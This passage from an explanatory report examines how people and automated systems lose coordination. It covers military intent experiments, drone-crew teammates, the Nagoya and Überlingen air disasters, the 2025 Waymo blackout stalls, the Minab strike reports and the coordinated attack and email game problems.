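Shattuck also ran an experiment to test whether subordinates would act on their commander's intent when the plan no longer applied. Four active-duty US battalions took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with an intent statement. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week writing their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander. The company commanders believed they were only practising writing orders.

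Shattuck's team then prepared two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the company from carrying out its task, but the company could still help achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the company had finished its task fairly easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said how they expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then gave their answers and explained their reasoning, and the battalion commanders judged whether the answers matched their expectations.

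Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that 17 responses (53%) matched their intent. Shattuck discounted six of these after studying the reasoning. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected answer by coincidence. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a decision substantially different from their own because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". This left 11 matches (34%).

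These results came from fairly favorable conditions. Nobody was under fire, everyone had days to study the orders, and Shattuck judged that the intent statements contained enough information to handle both surprises.

The successful company commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion order and its intent statement, and recognised the need to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally did not mention the intent statement. One wanted to reposition his company when there was no time to do so, which would have exposed it to attack from the side. A few put off acting until they had more information. Others kept to their assigned task even though nearby events had put the battalion's larger aim at risk, much as the drone planner kept searching the south bank.

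The company commanders had worked for their battalion commander for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not match their commander more often. But the study had only sixteen people and could have missed a weak or moderate effect, so familiarity may still help.

The percentages are also rough. If the 32 episodes were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true match rate would run from about 36% to 69% on the battalion commanders' count, and from 20% to 52% on Shattuck's. The real uncertainty is larger because each officer supplied two episodes and each battalion eight. The experiment therefore cannot provide a failure rate for armies in general, but it is good evidence that trained officers can study an order for a week, brief their plans back and still often act differently than their commander expects.

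### The same answer or an acceptable one

Stewart objects that Shattuck compared each response with the battalion commander's own solution instead of asking whether it was an acceptable way to serve the intent. On this view, the three answers that were "along the right lines" should count as successes. That makes 14 successes out of 32, or 44%, and some of the 15 rejected answers might also have been acceptable.

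Stewart traces the disagreement to two ideas of what intent is for. In "problem solving" armies, it guides the subordinate towards the solution the commander has in mind. In "problem bounding" armies, it marks out a set of acceptable solutions from which the subordinate may choose. He tentatively puts the US Army in the first group and the British, Canadian and Australian armies in the second. In one survey, 30 British and 30 American officers were asked whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. More than 80% of the British chose intent and none chose the task, while about 40% of the Americans chose intent and about 30% chose the task. The samples are small, and Stewart thinks the two groups may have understood "intent" differently.

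Letting decision-makers choose freely among acceptable solutions is riskier when they depend closely on each other, since two responses that are each acceptable may still send the boats and the drones to different streets. Shattuck gives the example of Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, in which General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders great independence. On one occasion, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective.

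### How misunderstandings stay hidden

An order contains only part of what its author means. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, compare intent to an iceberg. The stated aim is the part above the water, and below it is a much larger body of habits, values and expectations that the commander assumes others share. In Shattuck's experiment, some battalion and company commanders disagreed about what standard military terms meant. Two officers who define "delay" differently can both read an order carefully and still understand it differently.

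People may not discover such differences until they act on them. Klein and colleagues warn that parties looking at the same scene can wrongly believe they interpret it the same way. In their example, Bob needs to drive behind Alice to follow her home from a party, but a third person made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure she agreed to it. When Alice takes a series of side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off. If Bob makes a wrong turn, Alice may decide he now knows the way and stop waiting for him. Each has a plausible explanation for what the other did, so neither sees a reason to check.

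Silence can reinforce the mistake. Klein and colleagues note that people who share a routine can draw conclusions from what someone does not do. In the flood, the coordinator might assume that the drone planner's operator knows about the leak and would ask if anything were unclear. But the operator doesn't know there is any news, so asks nothing, and the coordinator becomes more confident that all is well.

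Andrew Leggatt found something similar in a larger experiment on a multinational headquarters whose staff worked in several countries. More than 100 participants judged whether statements about their commander's intent were true or false, and they answered correctly about 70% of the time. Participants from countries where English is not the main language did worse but were just as confident in their answers as everyone else.

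Leggatt also found that the teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best. All the teams were about equally good at recognising what the commander wanted, but the closer teams were better at rejecting false statements, so they had a clearer idea of what the commander did not want. Anti-goals came last in both rankings in the table, but Leggatt's result suggests that officers may be wrong to leave them out.

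Better command tools don't necessarily help teams understand intent. Jeffrey Thomas and colleagues used a version of Leggatt's test in an experiment with American and Singaporean participants. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, teams with basic tools understood intent better than teams with more sophisticated, fully connected ones.

### Briefing back and asking "what if"

Armies try to expose misunderstandings by having subordinates explain the order to the person who gave it. Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said* recommends two forms of this to business leaders. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the task and its purpose as soon as they receive the order. In a backbrief, they explain what they are going to do after making their own plans. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that a leader should learn from a flawed plan during the backbrief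 rather than carry it out, which would frustrate subordinates and waste resources.

According to Klein and colleagues, the recipient of a message has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Evidence of a later step is also evidence of the earlier ones, which helps to explain why a fuller reply is useful. If the boat commander replies "received", the coordinator knows only that the message arrived. If the reply is "I'm taking four boats north and leaving one at the bridge", the coordinator can see how the boat commander understood the message and correct any mistake.

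In Shattuck's study, company commanders had briefed their orders back, but many still failed to match their commander's intent when the situation changed. A backbrief can reveal a misunderstanding of the plan, but the subordinate's idea of the intent may go untested until the plan fails. Shattuck therefore proposed a training exercise in which commanders and subordinates respond separately to surprises and then watch recordings of each other's reasoning.

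*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a simpler version with 166 US soldiers in 49 teams. Leaders described a scenario, asked a series of "what if" questions and discussed why each answer did or did not fit their intent. The discussions lasted 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, 70% of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent, and subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leader's more closely than before.

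The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice or from having any long conversation with the leader. Some teams were made up of strangers, with a randomly chosen "commander". The study measured agreement straight after the discussion and did not test whether the soldiers made better decisions when a real plan failed.

The wording of intent also affects how consistently people interpret it. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people in a simulated law-enforcement task rank possible courses of action, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. Holder explains that some intent statements named a preferred course of action, while others gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. The priorities produced closer agreement and helped subordinates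 adapt. This makes sense because a priority still applies when a preferred course of action becomes impossible. Planning software can store such priorities as numerical weights.

Holder reviewed this research for the US Army Research Laboratory to work out what robots would need to follow a soldier's intent. He concluded that an intent statement alone would not be enough for robots, because it is not enough for people either. A robot would also need much of the background that soldiers get from the rest of the order and from their training.

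### A plan that needs no further messages

Another approach is to make the original idea so good that people need few messages later. *Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a report from the American research institute RAND, made this case. Its authors thought that military commanders had too much information and that engineers were responding with more technology. In their theory, the most important thing a commander and subordinates share is the command concept, a vision of the coming operation that guides decisions during it. Their extreme case was a concept so sound and well explained that the commander could leave before the battle began without affecting the outcome.

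New information would still matter. Builder and colleagues wanted a concept to include a contingency plan and signs that would show the concept was failing, and they thought a commander most needs news that contradicts the concept. If the flood coordinator had told everyone in the morning to move north in case of a leak in the north wall, a very short message in the afternoon would have been enough, provided it reached the drone planner.

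Their evidence is six battles. They rate Admiral Nimitz at Midway and General MacArthur at Inchon as near-ideal cases, in which the commanders had sound ideas and expressed them completely. Field Marshal Montgomery's plan for Operation Market Garden was clear but unsound, and he went ahead despite correct intelligence that should have made him change it. Expressing an idea clearly can therefore spread a commander's mistake to a whole army. Guderian at Sedan and Moore at Ia Drang had no clearly expressed concept and relied on doctrine and training.

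The RAND researchers chose these battles to illustrate their theory, and a sound concept is easier to recognise when one knows who won. The theory is also hard to test, because it treats a need for information during a battle as a sign that the original concept was flawed or badly explained. That may be fair if the commander overlooked something predictable, but no concept can cover everything that might happen. Shattuck's experiment raises a further problem, since his battalion commanders had a week to write their orders and may well have thought they had explained themselves completely. The RAND approach is most useful for reducing the number of messages so that people notice the few that matter.

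### An automated pilot in a drone crew

The studies so far tested communication between people. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a project that ran from 2011 to 2016 and replaced one member of a three-person drone crew with a computer program. The crew worked in a simulator and communicated by text chat. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft, and a photographer took pictures of targets. Each had information the others needed. For example, the photographer could get a good picture only if the pilot flew at a suitable height and speed.

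*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew. In the first, a computer program was the pilot. In the second, all three members were people new to the task. In the third, an experimenter acted as an expert pilot and helped the others share information at the right time.

*The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams* (2016) reports that crews with a synthetic teammate (a computer program) did as well as ordinary human crews over a whole mission but handled individual targets less efficiently. They also communicated differently, asking for information ("pulling") more than they offered it unasked ("pushing"), and this changed little over time.

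A person who pushes information has to know what a teammate will need and when. Pulling requires less understanding of the teammate, but it works only if people know there is something to ask about. A crew that relies on pulling can manage routine exchanges, such as asking for the correct height for the next photograph, and still miss an unexpected change. In the flood, the drone planner's operator could not have asked about a leak that nobody had mentioned.

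The program was built before language models could hold a fluent conversation, so its performance is little evidence of what a current AI agent could do in the same role. Language models have their own difficulties in long conversations, but understanding a short text message about altitude is no longer a serious obstacle.

However, some of the difficulty came from the people. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which some participants were told that their third teammate was a computer program and others that it was a person in another location. The teammate was always human. In preliminary observations, participants tended to ignore the supposed program and sent it terser messages. Because they did this with a human teammate, a better program would not necessarily change their behavior.

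In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues later studied a drone crew working under degraded conditions. The two human members volunteered more information to each other and their mutual trust increased, but both measures fell between the humans and the AI teammate. A person working with the experimenters played the AI, so the crew's expectations of an AI may have affected the results as well as its behaviour. The decline occurred in the conditions where a teammate most needs to be told about changes it does not know to ask about.

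## What has happened when people and automation worked to different goals?

The drone crews in these experiments flew a simulator, so nobody was harmed when they neglected a teammate. Accident investigators study the same kind of failure in real operations. Official reports describe two aviation disasters almost second by second, and public hearings have produced a fairly full account of a breakdown among driverless taxis in San Francisco. In all these cases, the divergence was between people and automation, unlike in the failures at Knight Capital and Amazon Web Services, where machines had different versions of a program or plan.

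### Nagoya, 1994: landing in go-around mode

The U.S. Air Force illustrated a conflict of goals with the example of a pilot who breaks off a landing while the automation continues it. The roles were reversed on China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 on final approach to Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying by hand when, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the GO lever, a control on the throttles that starts a go-around. The crew still meant to land. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds later, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

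The table follows the reconstruction in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese inquiry.

| Seconds after the lever | Crew | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer catches the GO lever, and the captain tells him to "disengage it" | Go-around mode comes on and thrust rises |
| 13 | The crew switch on both autopilots, with no clear announcement on the voice recording | The autopilots start working to the go-around mode |
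| 13–31 | The first officer pushes the nose down to get back to the landing path | The autopilots move the stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit |
| 57 | The captain takes the controls, 1.8 km from the runway | At about this time, an anti-stall function adds thrust, which pitches the nose up |
| 66 | The captain calls out "Go lever", and the crew go around after all | The aircraft climbs steeply and loses speed |
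| 80 | The crew fail to recover | The stall warning sounds |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground near the runway | |

An airliner's tail has two kinds of surface that raise or lower the nose. The pilot moves the elevators with the control wheel, while the larger stabiliser makes slower adjustments, which an autopilot can also command. When the first officer pushed on the wheel, the autopilots moved the stabiliser the other way to keep the aircraft on the path their mode required. Pushing harder did not cancel the mode. The software corrected for the push much as it would for a gust of wind, and could not identify it as a sign that the crew wanted to land.

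Switching off an automated system does not undo what it has already done. The autopilots were on for only about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed near its limit for more than 20 seconds after they were switched off. By the time the captain gave up the landing, the crew and the go-around mode had the same goal again, but the stabiliser's position made that goal very dangerous to pursue.

The captain had noticed the mismatch almost at once. He twice warned the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but neither pilot disengaged it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that they did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot, and it partly blamed unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual. The aircraft also had no warning to alert them directly to the stabiliser's position. The pilots therefore knew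 the automation's goal, but not how it was moving the stabiliser or how to change that goal.

Airbus had already designed a fix. A service bulletin, a manufacturer's notice to airlines about a modification, described a change to the flight computers that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. The first officer was pushing against the autopilots well above that height, so the change would probably have ended the conflict. But Airbus had classed the modification as "recommended" rather than "mandatory", and China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft.

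A week after the crash, the Taiwanese authorities ordered the airline to make the change, which it completed in September. The American regulator gave airlines 60 days from when its order took effect, while the French and Japanese regulators allowed 24 months. The US accident investigators, the NTSB (1994), went further and recommended that a pilot's input should disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode, and that crews should get an alert whenever the stabiliser moves, whatever commanded it. The Japanese commission added that training has limits, because people think less well under stress, and asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the design with that in mind.

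### Überlingen, 2002: two sources of orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Everyone involved had the same goal, to avoid a collision. The University of Bielefeld's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* notes that both crews were talking to the same controller in Zürich, who was working alone. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

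The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. At about the same time, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, TCAS issued coordinated advice for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the official German inquiry by the BFU, records in an appendix what the crews said in the last minute. One of the Tupolev's pilots reported that the system "says climb". Another replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

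Either the controller's plan or the system's plan would probably have worked on its own. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet when the planes collided, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends, as TCAS advised |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed** | They pass safely | They collide |
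| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised** | They pass safely | They pass safely |

The collision came from combining half of one plan with half of the other. In the flood, too, a boat commander and a drone planner can get the worst result if each makes a reasonable choice but the two choices do not match.

Only the Tupolev crew knew that the two instructions contradicted each other. TCAS gave its advice only to the pilots, so the controller couldn't learn of it unless a crew told him. The BFU timeline shows that the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio, but only in the last seconds, when both aircraft were already descending. The controller had no reason to think that his instruction was sending the Tupolev into the Boeing's path.

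The Tupolev's pilots had seconds to decide whether the controller or the automated collision-avoidance system had authority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found international regulations on how pilots should react to the system's advice ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The inquiry criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, most widely, and Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

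The rule is now that crews should follow TCAS over air traffic control, according to Code7700, a website for pilots. American-trained pilots already did this, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets worldwide standards, now agrees. A controller who hears that a crew is following TCAS advice must stop giving that aircraft manoeuvring instructions until the crew report that the conflict is over.

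The rule ranks TCAS above the controller for only one kind of decision, which lasts less than a minute. TCAS has already coordinated its instructions to the two crews when they hear them, while a controller has to do this by voice. The rule also lets each crew predict what the other will do without talking to them, but this works only if everyone follows it. In a later near miss, described in a 2013 report by Swiss investigators, one crew began by following TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

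### San Francisco, 2025: cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, though, the car sends a request to a remote assistant, an employee who confirms that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

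In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were out from noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also describes the backlog of requests and says that the company then directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back in waves.

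The cars had a workable rule for dark signals, but human attention ran short. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose each could answer one request a minute (an invented figure). At 65 requests a minute they would keep up, but at 80 the queue would grow by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an assistant. A modest rise in demand can therefore make a service that was keeping up get steadily slower.

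Waiting cars can also make other cars wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free certain cars before others could move. He suggests this is hard to manage if the company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

Most of the confirmation requests probably depended on the same fact: the power was out across the area. No car had information about the whole area, so each sent a separate request about its own intersection. A person with a map of the outage could have settled many of these requests with one message to the whole fleet. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The rule became outdated as the fleet grew, even though the individual cars had not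 changed. Waiting is sensible for one unsure car, but hundreds of cars waiting on jammed streets get in the way of ambulances.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls.

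Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Some accounts report this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could account for several stops. Waymo says that some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. This fits the city's count of at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve, which is about 4% of the stops. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so the amount of disruption isn't public.

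Waymo was in the best position to notice the problem early. It detected dark traffic signals at noon, and by 3 p.m. it was calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had some reason to wait, since the electricity supplier's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. It also had a different priority from the city. A Waymo manager told the March hearing that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. City officials had advised people to stay at home and wanted the streets clear.

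Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help staff notice an outage sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing context. The cars then send fewer requests, which should leave staff more time for questions that need a person.

### Emergency directives to driverless fleets

During the blackout, San Francisco could influence the fleet only by telephoning the company, and Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted its executives himself. California had already passed a law, AB 1777, to deal with this problem. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that legislators passed it in 2024, after public safety officials in San Francisco had raised concerns about driverless cars. The state published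 its first draft of the detailed rules in August 2024, more than a year before the blackout.

California adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can now send a company an electronic directive that closes an area to its cars. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving it, and no more of its cars may enter until the incident is over. Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with someone who knows the vehicle's situation. Companies must report cars that get stuck in traffic lanes and need someone to drive or retrieve them, and say whether several got stuck at the same time.

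This makes a fleet much easier to direct, since one message to a company can replace a phone call about each car. However, the two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars, and a car that is boxed in or waiting for a remote assistant may not be able to leave. A directive is also better suited to a fire on one block than to a blackout across a third of a city, where sending hundreds of cars away at once could add to the congestion. The directive doesn't include the reason for closing an area, so a company still needs staff who can work out what else the emergency requires.

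Regulators have continued to press robotaxi companies. KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that in July the US road safety agency told them to stop their vehicles from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a new penalty for blocking them for more than 30 minutes. In November the state went further and ordered Waymo off freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

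### Minab, 2026: reports of outdated intelligence

The deadliest of these cases is also the least settled. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that 156 people died, 120 of them children. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software. According to O'Connor, several news organisations have cited US officials who confirmed American involvement, and their reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

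If those reports are right, the divergence was in the facts, because the targeting data would have described the site as it used to be. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that AI's role is still unresolved because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, and retired general David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision. Both could be true, since a person can approve a recommendation without having the time or information to check it.

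Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, but it had not released them by 26 November. A UN fact-finding mission has published its own. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that it was hit by accident in an attack on a neighbouring military facility. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. These findings do not establish how the building came to be on the target list, or how much the software contributed.

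Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. He thought checking the result of a decision afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine had made it.

### Reasoning from failures

Investigators wrote about these events because they went badly wrong. If a crew select the wrong mode, notice it and land safely, nobody writes a long report about it. Accident reports are therefore not evidence of how often people and automation work to different goals, or of how often someone catches the problem in time. Waymo's count of 7,000 dark signals is unusual because it includes successes. Even so, dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 signals would not give a failure rate, since some of the stops had nothing to do with signals.

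Accidents also rarely have a single cause. The Japanese commission listed twelve factors that brought down Flight 140 "as a chain or a combination thereof". They include the design of the GO lever, the pilots' poor coordination, the anti-stall function and the decision not to make the modification mandatory. The conflict between the crew's goal and the autopilots' mode is part of several of the twelve, but a training manager or a regulator could emphasise a different failure. The commission did not estimate how much each factor contributed. Its report also includes nearly 50 pages of comments from France, where Airbus built the aircraft, and from Taiwan, where the airline was based.

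The evidence varies in quality too. Flight recorders provided data on Nagoya and Überlingen, whereas much of what we know about the San Francisco blackout comes from the company responsible for the cars. Hindsight affects all the accounts. A reader knows that the Tupolev's pilots should have climbed, but the pilots had only seconds to choose between two urgent instructions. Waymo's staff had five hours, but their cars were working well for most of that time.

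A single case can still disprove a general claim. Nagoya, for example, shows that a person who notices that the automation has the wrong goal cannot always correct it. It takes more evidence to show how common such failures are, or whether a remedy works. Mid-air collisions between airliners were very rare before Überlingen, so a long period without another one is weak evidence of how much the new rule on TCAS has helped. Near misses are more frequent and would make a better test, provided that crews and controllers report them.

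## Can separate decision-makers be sure that a change has reached everyone?

At Überlingen, the controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given the Tupolev's pilots, and the Boeing's crew reported their own descent too late to help. Confirming what was heard is useful, but if any message can get lost, no number of confirmations can make two parties certain that they will act together. Engineers therefore try to build systems that stay safe when some part has missed a change.

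### Two generals and a messenger

The proof uses a story that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, now known as the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured.

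Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, consider a night when every message between the generals arrives. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", but won't attack yet because A doesn't know that it arrived. General B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. B doesn't know whether A received it, and knows that A will stay in camp without it. A then has to confirm the confirmation, and so on, because whoever sent the latest message is always unsure whether it arrived.

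A cleverer scheme would not help. Suppose the generals have a scheme that guarantees they attack together or not at all, and one night they attack after five messages have arrived. The sender of the fifth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so would also have attacked if it had been lost. The guarantee means the other general would then have attacked too, so four messages are enough. The same reasoning reduces four to three, and eventually to none. But without any messages the generals have no plan and neither attacks, so no such scheme can exist.

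The problem remains even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time. Halpern and Moses proved that no scheme can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow.

### Everyone knows that everyone knows

Halpern and Moses explained the generals' difficulty in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. Each message adds at most one level of this knowledge. When the first message arrives, B knows what A wants, and when the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows. The generals therefore can't reach common knowledge, however many messages arrive.

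A puzzle about muddy children shows why the levels matter. Two children each have mud on their forehead, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has realised that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked this out, because neither would have known that the other had been told.

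Similarly, the flood coordinator could phone the boat commander and the drone planner's operator separately about the move north, but neither would know that the other had heard. Announcing the move on an open radio channel, where each can hear the other acknowledge it, would give them a much better basis for moving together.

According to Halpern and Moses, even people in the same room cannot, strictly speaking, gain common knowledge of a new fact, because nobody knows exactly when each of the others took it in. People still coordinate because few tasks require certainty or perfect timing.

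### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even many confirmations can be much less useful than common knowledge. The game can be applied to the flood example if two separate charities run the boats and drones and each counts only its own results. Going north is worth 2 to each charity if the wall is leaking and both go. A charity that goes north alone, or when there is no leak, loses 4. Staying south is worth 0. A charity should therefore go north only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will go as well.

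Only the boat charity can learn of a leak. If there is a leak, the boat charity's computer automatically sends a message to the drone charity's computer, and the two computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until a message is lost. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost, and each charity can see how many messages its own computer has sent. The prior probability of a leak is 49%, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

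If the drone charity receives nothing, the chance of a leak is only about 9%, so it stays south. If the boat charity knows of a leak and has sent one message but received no confirmation, either its message was lost, which had a 10% chance, or the message arrived and the confirmation was lost, which had a 9% chance. The chance that the drone charity received the message is therefore 9 in 19, or about 47%. That is below two-thirds, so the boats stay south.

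If the drone charity has received one message, it knows about the leak. But if its confirmation was lost, the boat charity is in the position just described and will stay south. The chance of this is again about 53%, so the drones stay south too. The same argument applies after two messages, or fifty, so neither charity moves even though both know about the leak and each knows that the other knows.

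Fewer confirmations would help them. If the boat charity's computer sent one message and the drone charity's computer did not reply, the boat charity would be 90% sure that the message had arrived, and both could go. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) studied a version in which sending a message is voluntary and lowers the sender's payoff. They found one stable outcome in which a single message is enough to coordinate the players, and another in which the players ignore messages.

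A third party can also help. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. The flood coordinator is well placed to be that mediator.

The paradox also depends on each charity looking after itself. In the original flood example, the boats and drones share one payoff, so staying south while the other goes north is just as bad as going north alone. The boat commander needed to be only 29% sure that the drones would go north before doing the same, so 47% was more than enough. An organisation whose members share a payoff is less likely to get stuck. It still could if the commander expects to be blamed for going alone but not for staying put.

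### Acting without certainty

Halpern and Moses point out that the generals could use a scheme that works with high probability. The simplest is to repeat the message. If a general sends three copies, each with an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Texts sent through the same flooded phone mast are likely to be lost together, so three are little better than one, and the coordinator should also use the radio or send someone on foot.

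Waiting for a reply before acting can make the outcome worse. In the flood, working together is worth 10 in the north and 4 in the south, and splitting up is worth nothing. Suppose the commander sends the drone planner one message, which has a 10% chance of being lost, and goes north without waiting for a reply. The average result is 9. If the commander waits for a reply that is equally likely to be lost, both go north 81% of the time, both stay south 10% of the time, and the drones go north alone 9% of the time, so the average falls to 8.5. A missing reply is a good reason to resend the message, but it doesn't always justify staying put.

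Deadlines help when messages are reliable but slow. Halpern and Moses give an example in which a message arrives either at once or after a fixed delay, say one minute. The sender has to wait a minute to be sure that the message has arrived. The recipient doesn't know whether it was delayed, so they have to wait another minute to be sure that the sender is sure, and each further level of knowledge takes longer still. But if the message includes the time it was sent and both parties have accurate clocks, a message marked 14:00 is common knowledge at 14:01. The coordinator can then order everyone to move at 14:10, which leaves time for the message to arrive and for people to prepare.

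With agreed defaults, people know what to do when no message comes. Halpern and Moses note that if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. So a rule that all boats leave the water at dusk works even if every radio fails. The rescuers could also agree that any drone that loses contact for ten minutes will return to the town hall, which would give the boat commander a fairly good idea of where the missing drones were going. Such rules have to be in place before the failure, and they can become outdated, as Waymo's rule about waiting for confirmation did.

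### Orders with numbers and expiry dates

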